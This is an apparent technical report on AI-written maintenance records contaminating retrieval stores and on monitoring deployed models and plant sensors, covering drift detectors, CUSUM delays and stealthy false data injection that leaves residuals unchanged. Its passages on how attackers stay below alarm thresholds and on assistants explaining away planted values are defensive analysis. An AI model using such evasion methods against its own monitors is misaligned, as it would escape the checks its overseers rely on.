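These experiments differ greatly from factory use. They used tables about hiring, birth rates, policing, motivation and self-driving cars, mostly subjects on which experts disagree. The agents chose from public data, whereas a plant's assistant usually reads an internal store that fewer people can alter. Checks against physical limits could also expose some false plant data. However, the audit also looked for scientific papers citing the dataset and signs of popularity such as download counts, which a pump's maintenance history lacks.

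The tendency to blame the method still matters in industrial plants, because an assistant that explains away a planted value as a calibration error would usually sound sensible.

### How a wrong diagnosis becomes a record

False records can build up in a retrieval system without an attacker. Suppose pump 12 starts to vibrate because of a worn bearing, but the assistant attributes the vibration to a misaligned coupling. A technician realigns the coupling, the vibration drops slightly, and the technician pastes the assistant's explanation into the work order. When pump 15 vibrates three months later, the search finds that work order, and the assistant reports that a misaligned coupling caused a similar fault on pump 12.

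The first answer was a hallucination, but the second accurately repeats a record, so a check that compares it with its source will pass it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that stored interactions can become "silently authoritative" in this way, turning a temporary error into a lasting one. They also describe how polished text can lose the uncertainty of the original. For example, "possibly the coupling" in a conversation easily becomes "cause: coupling" in a work order.

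Errors can also enter when software saves or retrieves a record. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for the memory systems of AI agents, describes frequent fabrications, errors, conflicts and omissions at these stages. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated documents into other languages and back, and longer chains of translation distorted the text more.

Cautious wording does not necessarily stop a false claim from spreading. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four language models write short articles about 12 facts over five rounds, using a mix of true and false sources. From the third round on, one group of writers received articles from the previous round, while the other received outside texts instead. In the final round, 92 of 96 articles in the first group contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 in the second, but only 14 in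 the first group endorsed it, against 22 in the second.

A work order that reads "earlier reports mention a misaligned coupling" would fit this pattern, because it repeats the full diagnosis without endorsing it. The evidence for a general effect is fairly weak, since one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles. The writers also received far more false outside texts than true ones, so the high totals are weak evidence about an ordinary archive.

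Liu also replaced false details in some of the returned articles with vague wording. This made almost no difference across the 12 facts, apparently because the outside sources still supplied the same claims. If a utility cleans up its AI-written work orders but leaves the false manual page in the store, the error may come back.

AI-written text can also crowd out the originals. Chen, He and colleagues (*Spiral of Silence*, 2024) added AI answers to a document store over ten rounds and found that search systems consistently ranked them above human-written text. Between the first and last rounds, the chance of finding a correct answer among the top five results fell by an average of 21.4 percent on one set of questions and 19.4 percent on another. The accuracy of the final answers stayed about the same, so someone who checked only those would not have noticed the change. The questions covered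 general knowledge, which the models may partly have known already, whereas they would not have known a plant-specific value such as the torque for pump 12.

### How fast false records could build up

A simple model shows how small errors can add up. Assume that:

- all records are true at the start
- AI rewrites 20 percent of the records in each cycle
- a rewrite of a true record is false 2 percent of the time
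- a rewrite of a false record is always false

These are invented inputs, not measurements from a plant. If *f* is the share of false records, each cycle makes 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percent, of the true records false:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + 0.004 × (1 − fₜ)

After *t* cycles, the share of true records is 0.996ᵗ. After 50 cycles, or just under a year if each cycle lasts a week, about 82 percent of the records are true and about 18 percent are false, even though 98 percent of rewrites of true records are correct throughout.

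Now suppose that staff find and correct a share *c* of the false records in each cycle:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + 0.004 × (1 − fₜ) − c × fₜ

The share of false records levels off at 0.004 / (0.004 + c).

| False records corrected per cycle | False after 10 cycles | After 25 | After 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

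Correcting 10 percent of false records per cycle therefore holds their share near 4 percent. In an archive of 10,000 records, about 385 would be false, and staff would correct about 38 per cycle while AI created another 38. Finding those 38 is difficult, because staff who picked records at random would have to check 1,000 per cycle and recognise every error.

AI could help check records, but it may miss the errors that matter most. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) found that AI agents did worse on errors that require knowledge of the process or of how the records fit together than on simpler ones such as misspellings. For example, recognising that "misaligned coupling" is the wrong entry requires knowing that the bearing was worn. The study used artificial logs, so results on real ones may differ.

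*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) models the same loop for the web in more detail, with separate stores for web pages, search results, training data and the language model. The paper concludes that rapid adoption of AI and heavy reliance on it can outpace human checking. The same risk appears in the simple record model, where the result depends on how the rate of correction compares with the rate of new errors.

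### Model collapse: the same loop in training

Developers can also feed AI-written text back into training, which can lead to what researchers call model collapse. Garetto and colleagues summarise work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained on earlier models' output first lose the rare cases in the original data. Later models can end up with a much narrower range of outputs that no longer resembles that data.

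Suppose one bearing record in 100 describes an unusually fast failure. A model learns this proportion perfectly and generates 100 new records. The chance that none of them describes a fast failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, a second model trained only on the new records cannot learn that fast failures occur, even though they are the failures the utility most needs to predict.

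Whether a model collapses depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the real data. Garetto and colleagues cite a reply in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that developers can prevent collapse by adding generated data to the existing data instead of replacing the existing data. Kasneci and Kasneci write that the severity of collapse depends on access to fresh human-written data and on how developers choose their training data. Training on AI-written text therefore does not inevitably cause collapse.

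Keeping the old data does not solve contamination, because it preserves the false work order about pump 12 along with the record of the rare bearing failure. A utility's archive could be varied and show no sign of collapse even if a fifth of its records were wrong.

### Labels, separate stores and independent sources

The utility could label each record to show whether a person or an AI system wrote it, which earlier records it drew on, and whether anyone checked it against the equipment. Recording that check matters because a technician may approve a diagnosis without opening the pump. Labelling by author alone would fail if a technician pasted AI text into a field meant for human notes.

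Some experimental evidence supports linking records to the earlier ones they depend on. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested how an AI agent can repair stored memories after one they depend on becomes outdated. The repaired system made at most 0.08 errors per test episode when a language model had identified which memories depended on which, and at least 0.60 when the same number of links were placed at random. If the utility discovers that the diagnosis for pump 12 was wrong, it could use such links to find the later work orders that repeated it. In a related test, even perfect links left at least 1.48 errors per episode when the search randomly missed a quarter of the memories it needed, so links cannot make up for poor retrieval.

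The utility could also keep AI-written records in a separate store and search the manuals and measured results first. This would stop AI summaries from pushing the originals out of the top results, as they did in the study by Chen and colleagues. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend keeping collections that people have reviewed and showing users when sources conflict. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on argument rather than experiment. Separation could also make a recent repair harder to find, because a correct AI summary may be the only record of it. Nor would it protect against a false page that someone has placed among the manuals.

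Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose each rewrite in the record model draws on three records instead of one and follows the majority, with the same 2 percent chance of a new error. The share of false records settles at about 2.1 percent even without correction, because a false record is usually drawn alongside two true ones. But if one false source is enough to make the rewrite false, half of all records are false after 14 cycles.

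If the three records are copies of one another, the majority rule offers no protection and the share again reaches 18 percent after 50 cycles. For example, three work orders that name the coupling as the cause may all come from the assistant's first guess about pump 12. Liu therefore suggests that retrieval systems record which texts derive from which, so that rewrites of one account do not count as separate evidence. A vibration measurement from pump 15 would be better evidence than any of the three work orders, because it does not depend on what anyone wrote about pump 12.

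## Why ordinary monitoring misses slow loss of accuracy

Routine monitoring checks that the software is running and that its numbers look normal. A model can pass both checks for months while its accuracy falls. Monitoring rarely includes the comparisons that can expose errors, such as checking a false work order against a vibration measurement from pump 15.

### A working service and a wrong estimate

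Suppose the utility's dashboard shows that the bearing model was available 99.9 percent of the time last month, answered within 0.2 seconds, and never gave an estimate outside 0 to 200 weeks. The dashboard would look the same if the model gave 80 weeks for a bearing with 40 weeks left. Uptime and latency only measure whether the server answers and how fast. The permitted range has to cover new bearings, so an estimate for this one could be 160 weeks too high and still fall within it. A limit on sudden changes would catch a jump, but not an error that grows by half a week at a time.

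*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) separates operational monitoring, which checks that a service runs consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks that it still works as intended. NIST published the report as AI 800-4 in March 2026, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners seemed more concerned about how to measure functionality than about what to measure.

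Even when accuracy is measured, a failure can go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Similarly, if a maintenance assistant began to blame every pump vibration on a misaligned coupling, its accuracy could hold steady as long as most of the pumps did have that fault.

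### Outcomes that arrive late or never

It takes 40 weeks to check an estimate of 40 weeks by waiting, and one outcome says little about the model. Suppose 95 percent of its estimates used to be close enough to be useful, and now only 90 percent are. The utility needs about 76 outcomes before that drop equals two standard errors:

2 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 76) ≈ 0.05

If it learns the true outcome for 20 bearings a year, this takes almost four years. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes a way to detect drift without labels, notes that in many real settings labels arrive too late or not at all.

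When crews replace a part because the model predicts failure, they never see whether it would have failed. Suppose that in one year they replace 30 bearings on the model's advice, and another 5 fail without warning. The maintenance records are the same whether all 30 would have failed or only 10. If all 30 would have failed, the model caught 30 of 35 failures, or 86 percent. If only 10 would have failed, it caught 10 of 15, or 67 percent, and the crews threw away 20 good bearings.

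When a crew replaces a bearing before it fails, the record gives only a lower limit on the bearing's life. Statisticians call this a censored observation. If the crew removed the bearing after 30 weeks of use, an estimate of 20 weeks was too low. But the record cannot show that an estimate of 80 weeks was too high, even if the bearing would have failed in week 31. Early replacement can therefore expose underestimates but not overestimates, which are more dangerous.

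The crew can measure the wear on the bearings it removes, but estimating how many more weeks they would have lasted requires another model. The utility could also let some randomly chosen low-risk pumps run to failure. This would show how accurate the model is on average for such pumps, but not whether any particular replacement was necessary.

### Why tests on inputs cannot find a changed relation

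Without outcomes, a monitor has to work with the model's inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof that such a monitor can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Let X be all the data the monitor can read and Y the outcome. Whatever the monitor calculates is a function of X, written T(X). If the distribution of X stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X), even if the relation between X and Y has changed. An alarm based on T(X) is then no more likely than before the change.

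Suppose the utility switches to a make of bearing that fails sooner once it starts to vibrate:

| Vibration | Share of pumps | Fail within 10 weeks, old make | Fail within 10 weeks, new make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| High | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The overall failure rate rises from 30 to 50 percent, but the monitor still finds that half the pumps have high vibration.

The proof also covers the model's estimates, its stated confidence and its disagreement with a frozen reference model, because all of these are functions of X. In the paper's test on data where only the relation between X and the outcome had changed, the indicators did not change at all. The proof guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked correctly.

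In practice, the inputs often change at the same time as the relation. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), drift detectors that work without labels depend on this. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise concludes that such methods can find a changed relation only when the inputs change too. A new sensor can sometimes make the change detectable. If the new bearings also run hotter, adding a temperature reading to X gives the monitor an input that changes.

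### How long a small shift stays hidden

Even when a fault does change the readings, the change may be small compared with their normal scatter. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, the tool that Hu and colleagues used to look for poisoned records, can find such changes by keeping a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − d/2)

Here zₙ is the latest residual in standard deviations, and d is the size of shift the chart should find. While the pump is healthy, z averages zero, so subtracting d/2 keeps S near zero. After a shift of d, S rises by an average of d/2 per reading until it passes the alarm limit. With d = 1, five hourly readings might look like this:

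| Hour | Residual z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

An alarm set at three standard deviations would ignore every one of these readings, but S is already building up.

A higher alarm limit causes fewer false alarms and longer delays. A common approximation for the average delay is:

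delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / (d²/2)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) interprets the numerator of this formula as the amount of evidence needed for an alarm, and the denominator as the average amount each reading supplies after the change. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM is optimal by a standard measure of worst-case delay, so no other chart can avoid the trade-off.

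With one false alarm per 10,000 hourly readings, the numerator is 9.21. A shift of 1 standard deviation then takes about 18 hours to detect, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 77 days. The smaller shift takes 100 times as long because the formula squares d.

This formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare for the size of the shift. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that it no longer holds if the shift shrinks as the limit on false alarms tightens. A better approximation for small shifts first finds the alarm threshold h:

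mean time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / (d²/2)

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / (d²/2)

The table compares both approximations with an alarm that checks each reading separately. All three allow one false alarm per 10,000 hours (about 417 days).

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, simple formula | CUSUM, better approximation | Alarm on single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 hours | 15 hours | 13 days |
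| 0.1 | 77 days | 25 days | 282 days |
| 0.01 | 21 years | 235 days | 400 days |

The simple formula therefore overestimates how long small shifts stay hidden, but 25 days is still a long delay for a bearing with only weeks left. At a shift of 0.01, the delay is more than half the usual time between false alarms, so an alarm is only weak evidence of a fault. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm.

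These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings, a known baseline, and a sudden shift that stays constant and matches the d in the chart. Plants often violate these assumptions:

- A warm day affects many readings in a row, so 1,000 hourly readings provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.
- A baseline estimated from 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the shift the utility may want to find.
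- A chart designed for a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from every reading, so it needs about 118 days to find a shift of 0.1, instead of 25.

A slow ramp is harder to detect than a sudden shift because its early readings contain almost no evidence. Suppose a sensor's error grows steadily and reaches one standard deviation after 1,000 hours. The evidence in each reading grows with the square of the error, so the total grows with the cube of time. Halfway through the time to an alarm, the utility has only an eighth of the evidence it needs. By the simple reasoning above, even a detector given the shape of the ramp in advance would need about 16 days, against 18 hours for a sudden shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation would not start to rise steadily until hour 500. By then, online retraining may have adapted the model to the error.

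### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 time windows, and one in 1,000 contains a fault. The detector catches 95 percent of the faulty windows and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the healthy ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty windows | 95 | 5 |
| Healthy windows | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. A detector that caught every fault would barely improve this figure, because most alarms come from healthy windows. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise the share of real alarms to about 49 percent. Requiring a second, equally good detector to agree would instead raise it to about 90 percent, but only if the two made independent errors. Detectors that share a sensor or training data often make the same mistakes.

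The length of a window also affects how often false alarms occur. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about one false alarm every six weeks if the detector makes a decision every hour, but about one every 17 minutes if it makes one every second. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore recommends reporting the expected time between false alarms instead of a percentage.

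Operators who keep responding to false alarms may ignore the next alarm or ask for a higher threshold. A higher threshold delays detection, especially of small faults. Reducing the CUSUM chart's false alarms from one per 10,000 hours to one per 100,000 hours increases the delay for a shift of 1 from 15 to about 20 hours. For a shift of 0.1, the delay increases from 25 to about 44 days.

### How a controller can hide a faulty sensor

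In the earlier tank example, a controller that relied on the failing sensor kept the reading at 50 cm while the real level fell. By the time the sensor read 20 cm too high, the real level was 30 cm.

The flow meters could in principle reveal the missing water. If the tank has a base of 2 square metres, lowering the level by 20 cm releases 400 litres. If the sensor fails within an hour while 10,000 litres pass through the tank, those 400 litres are 4 percent of the flow, which a good meter could detect. If the error develops over ten weeks, the difference is about 6 litres a day out of 240,000, which no ordinary flow meter would register.

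Faulty valves and pumps are easier to correct than faulty sensors. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attacker who manipulated equipment that keeps a power grid at 60 hertz. A controller with an integral term, which adds up past errors and keeps adjusting until the error is gone, eventually brought the frequency back to 60. When the attacker faked a sensor reading instead, the integral term made no difference in the long run, because it corrected the false reading rather than the real frequency.

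This correction can hide a worn valve too, because the tank level still looks normal. But the controller has to open the valve further than before, so the utility can find the fault by monitoring the commands as well as the level.

### False data that leaves the residuals unchanged

Power grids have many more meters than they strictly need, so a control centre can check the readings against each other. It uses them to estimate the state of the grid, then calculates what each meter should have shown. If the differences between the actual and calculated readings, called residuals, are too large, it assumes that some of the data is bad.

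Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can change the estimate without changing the residuals. They used a simplified linear model of a grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state of the grid, e is the measurement error, and H describes how the readings depend on the state. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, the estimate x̂ becomes x̂ + c, and the residuals are:

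(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

A toy grid has one unknown quantity, whose true value is 10. Meter A measures that quantity, and meter B measures twice its value.

| | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 10.1 | 19.9 | 9.98 | 0.12 and −0.06 |
| 3 added to A only | 13.1 | 19.9 | 10.58 | 2.52 and −1.26 |
| 3 added to A and 6 to B | 13.1 | 25.9 | 12.98 | 0.12 and −0.06 |

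When the attacker changes both meters consistently, the estimate is wrong by 3 but the residuals do not change, so lowering the alarm threshold cannot help.

In simulations of five standard test grids, an attacker could cause some undetected error by altering four well-chosen meters. In the largest grid, with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually set one chosen quantity to a false value by altering 10. An attacker who controlled a random selection of meters needed far more, roughly 30 to 70 percent in the larger grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter stress that the attacker must also know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to obtain.

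Real grids behave less simply than the linear model, but *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to the nonlinear equations for alternating current. Residual tests measure how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible state. If false readings describe a possible but wrong state, that distance is small, however the attacker produced them.

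Some false data, however, fits the physics more closely than real data does. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, studied neural networks that learn from past measurements to generate fake ones. Training rewards these networks for predicting the average reading in each situation, so their output tends to lack the random noise of real meters, which makes the residuals smaller than normal.

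The standard test flags only large residuals, so Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit to flag unusually small ones too. In a simulated 14-bus grid (a bus is a connection point), the median combined size of the residuals was 40.2 for normal data and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the fake data. Across this grid and a larger one, the new test found 89 to 99 percent of the fake readings, while the standard test found at most 5 percent. The new test raised false alarms on about 4 percent of normal data.

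This improvement takes little extra work because control centres already calculate the number it uses. Detection was weaker, at 70 to 88 percent, when the simulated meter noise was correlated or not normally distributed. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the lower limit. The test would not help against the 2009 attack, which preserves the noise by adding false values to genuine readings.

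### Limiting the damage of attacks that raise no alarm

If an attacker always stays below the alarm threshold, every detector's detection rate is zero by definition, so the rate can't be used to compare them. Urbina and colleagues instead compare detectors by how far such an attacker can push the process in a given time, using detectors with the same expected time between false alarms.

One test used a water-treatment testbed with a tank that closes its inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres and overflows when the real level reaches 1.1 metres. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. If the gap between them exceeds 0.3 metres when the reported level reaches 0.8, the tank overflows.

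With an alarm on single readings, the attacker can add an error just below the threshold at every step. CUSUM adds up these errors and subtracts a small fixed amount at each step. Once the sum reaches its limit, the attacker can add only that amount each time. In the tests, single-reading alarms prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms, whereas CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That may be tolerable for one tank, but a plant with 100 such detectors would get a false alarm about every 1.7 minutes.

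CUSUM also did better on data from a working US water facility and in the grid simulation. Most of the earlier research that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used tests on single readings.

A better model of the process also slows the attacker down. In another part of the testbed, the water becomes dangerously acidic below pH 5. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to lower the pH that far against the best model, and less than three against the other two. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely, so the delay helps only if someone checks the water in time.

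These results assume that the attack raises no alarms, which might look odd to an operator used to regular false alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes hidden attacks that avoid this problem by triggering alarms at the normal false-alarm rate.

### What practitioners lack, and what more data would fix

Rao and colleagues list five main problems with functionality monitoring: too few high-quality ground-truth datasets, no established baselines or thresholds, difficulty detecting drift, the effort of tracking performance over long periods, and a lack of tools for comparing models. Practitioners also wanted trusted standards for all kinds of monitoring. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what to do once a monitor found an anomaly.

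The workshops included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, so these complaints are probably widespread. But the report focuses on generative AI and does not measure how common each problem is in factories or utilities.

Bajaj calls a monitoring blind spot incidental if the available signals could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right monitor, and structural if nothing computed from those signals could reveal it. Bajaj also finds that 53 percent of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent. This is weak evidence about the true rate, because the sample contains only failures that eventually became public.

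The dashboard at the start of this section has an incidental blind spot if the utility already holds inspection results that nobody compares with the model's estimates. The other limits differ in whether more of the same data would help:

| Limit | Would more of the same data help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive late | Yes, but slowly | Inspecting more bearings |
| Replacement removes the outcome | No | Measuring wear on removed parts, letting some low-risk pumps run to failure |
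| The relation changes but the inputs do not | No | Outcomes, or a sensor that responds to the change |
| Small shifts take long to detect | Yes, if the extra readings are independent | Less noisy sensors |
| Most alarms are false | Only if it reduces false alarms | A second check with independent errors |
| A controller hides a sensor's error | No, if the error grows slowly | A separate level measurement |
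| False data leaves the residuals unchanged | No | A meter the attacker cannot alter |

Averaging several sensors can shorten detection delays considerably. If four vibration sensors on the same pump have independent noise, averaging them halves the noise, so a real change in the bearing is twice as large relative to it. By the simple formula, this cuts the delay to a quarter, from 77 days to about 19 for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations on one sensor. If only one of the four sensors is drifting, averaging dilutes its error, so the utility should compare it with the other three instead.

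## How drift detectors work and what they can and cannot find

A drift detector compares recent data about a deployed model with earlier data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. The three main families of detectors differ in the data they need.

| Family | Input | What it calculates | Raises an alarm when | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tests | Outputs and true outcomes | Error rate | Errors rise above their earlier level | Faults whose outcomes have not arrived yet |
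| Data comparisons | Inputs or outputs | Distance between old and new data | The distance is larger than chance would explain | A changed relation between inputs and outcome |
| Accuracy estimates | The model's confidence, or a second model's answers | Estimated accuracy | The estimate falls below a limit | Confident errors, or errors both models share |

### Counting errors with DDM and ADWIN

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), a standard error test, keeps a running error rate p over all n outcomes so far, with its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, and compares later values with them:

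warning: p + s ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ

alarm: p + s ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

Suppose the utility has checked 400 of the bearing model's estimates and found 20 wrong. Then p is 5 percent, s is about 1.1 percent, and the alarm limit is about 8.3 percent. If the error rate now doubles to 10 percent, DDM gives a warning after about 116 more outcomes and an alarm after about 345, which would take about 17 years at 20 outcomes a year.

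DDM is slow here partly because it averages new errors with old results. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) instead keeps a window of recent outcomes and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts' error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and reports a change.

The false-alarm rate of an error test depends heavily on the model it monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on the same gradually drifting data with different models. DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms with a simple probabilistic classifier and about 1,400 with a decision tree. A utility therefore can't assume a published rate will hold for its own model.

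When outcomes arrive late, every method that needs them detects drift later. In *What Changed?*, one detector found a changed relation after 1,300 observations when outcomes arrived immediately, and after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 observations late.

### Comparing old and new inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one sensor's old and new readings. For every possible value, it calculates the share of readings at or below that value in each set, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With n independent readings in each set, it raises an alarm at the 5 percent level if

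gap > 1.36 × √(2/n)

Suppose half of last month's vibration readings were below 3.0 millimetres per second, but only 40 percent of this month's are. If the gap is no larger at any other vibration level, the test statistic is 0.10. With 200 readings from each month, the alarm limit is 0.136 and the test raises no alarm, but with 1,000 from each, the limit falls to 0.061 and the test raises an alarm. More data makes the test more sensitive to all changes, including harmless ones such as warmer water.

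*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) points out that the KS test ignores changes in how sensors vary together, because it handles each sensor separately. Suppose a tank's level used to rise when the inlet valve was open and now rises when the valve is shut. Each signal can have the same distribution as before, so the test does not detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the sensors at once. It uses a function k that measures how similar two sets of readings are:

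MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the old and new data follow the same distribution, readings are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the threshold for reporting a change, the software shuffles readings between the sets many times and recalculates the result each time. With a suitable k and enough data, MMD can in principle find any change in the distribution. In practice, how well it works depends heavily on the choice of k.

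In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data. The test included the population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure that sorts readings into bins and adds up the changes in each bin's share. It also included a classifier trained to tell old data from new.

| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, 50 records a day | False alarm days out of 30, 200 records a day | Detection of an artificial shift in one input |
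|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | Not reported |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | Up to 46% of days |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | Up to 90% of days |
| MMD, default settings | 0.4 | 0.0 | Almost none |

PSI does badly on small batches because chance alone can bring it close to the usual alarm limit of 0.2. With 50 records in ten bins, chance produces a PSI of about 0.18 for each input, compared with about 0.02 with 500 records.

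The low KS false-alarm rates are harder to explain, because a single test at the 5 percent level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and Singh tested up to 14 inputs. The tables also list the same number of false alarms with and without a correction for multiple tests, though the text describes a large reduction. A plant should therefore measure false alarms on its own data before relying on these rates.

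A detector's window length can also cause it to miss changes. Many detectors compare two neighbouring windows of equal length. Hinder and colleagues prove that such a detector misses any change that repeats with a period equal to the window length, because both windows then contain the same mixture of readings. For example, a detector with one-week windows would miss a pump overheating every Monday once the pattern was established.

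A longer window can filter out routine variation. When Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in a water network, detectors with one-day windows flagged weekends, because people use water differently then. With one-week windows, they mainly detected the leak. Running detectors with different window lengths together means fewer changes go undetected, but it brings back some of the weekend alarms.

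### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model predicts whether each bearing will last another ten weeks and gives a confidence for each answer. On 1,000 checked cases, it was right 90 percent of the time. ATC finds the confidence that 90 percent of those cases exceeded, say 0.72. If only 84 percent of this month's cases exceed 0.72, ATC estimates this month's accuracy at 84 percent.

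In the researchers' tests, which used mostly images, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, on heart scans with artificial changes, estimates of accuracy on rare classes were off by an average of 15.1 percentage points when made by averaging the model's confidence, and by 3.2 points when made with ATC.

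Another approach is to train a second model and count how often it disagrees with the first. If the two tend to make mistakes on different cases, more disagreement suggests more errors.

Both approaches use only the inputs, so they too can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, such as one caused by a new make of bearing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the model may then stay confident in predictions that are now wrong. If it is 90 percent confident that certain pumps will last ten weeks, but only 70 percent now do, the estimate is 20 points too high. A second model trained on the same records from before the change will make the same mistake.

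*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) found this problem in real data about networks of linked items, where ATC and disagreement could both greatly overestimate accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the weakness of existing methods to taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, and adds a general-purpose model as a second source. That could help with unfamiliar inputs, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to contain information about how long the new bearings last.

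### Checking every day without accumulating false alarms

A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If the utility runs it on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. A stricter daily limit would fix this but make real faults harder to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that people can check as often as they like. It calculates an upper bound on the model's original error rate and a lower bound on its current one, which it updates with every new outcome. The alarm rule is:

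lower bound on current errors > upper bound on original errors + tolerance

The bounds account for continual checking, so the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tolerated a 10-point rise in errors. The only distortion that consistently triggered an alarm was moving the digits within the image, although to a person this looks like the mildest one.

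A betting game shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose a maintenance assistant normally gets 1 percent of values wrong, and a technician checks a random series of its answers. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each wrong answer doubles the gambler's money, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1 percent. If the error rate is still 1 percent, the game is fair:

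0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

Mathematicians call the gambler's money in a fair game a martingale. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The utility can therefore raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the error rate has risen to 2 percent, the money tends to grow and reaches $20 after roughly 850 checks on average. These bets suit a rise from a known 1 percent to exactly 2 percent, and a gambler who didn't know those rates would usually need more checks.

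### Conformal prediction and conformal martingales

Conformal prediction turns a single estimate into a range that contains the true value with a chosen frequency. Suppose the utility knows the true remaining life of 99 bearings and how far off the model's estimate was for each. It sorts these errors by size, and the 90th smallest is 12 weeks. For a new bearing with an estimate of 40 weeks, the range is 28 to 52 weeks. Ranges built this way contain the true value at least 90 percent of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, but its ranges will be wide.

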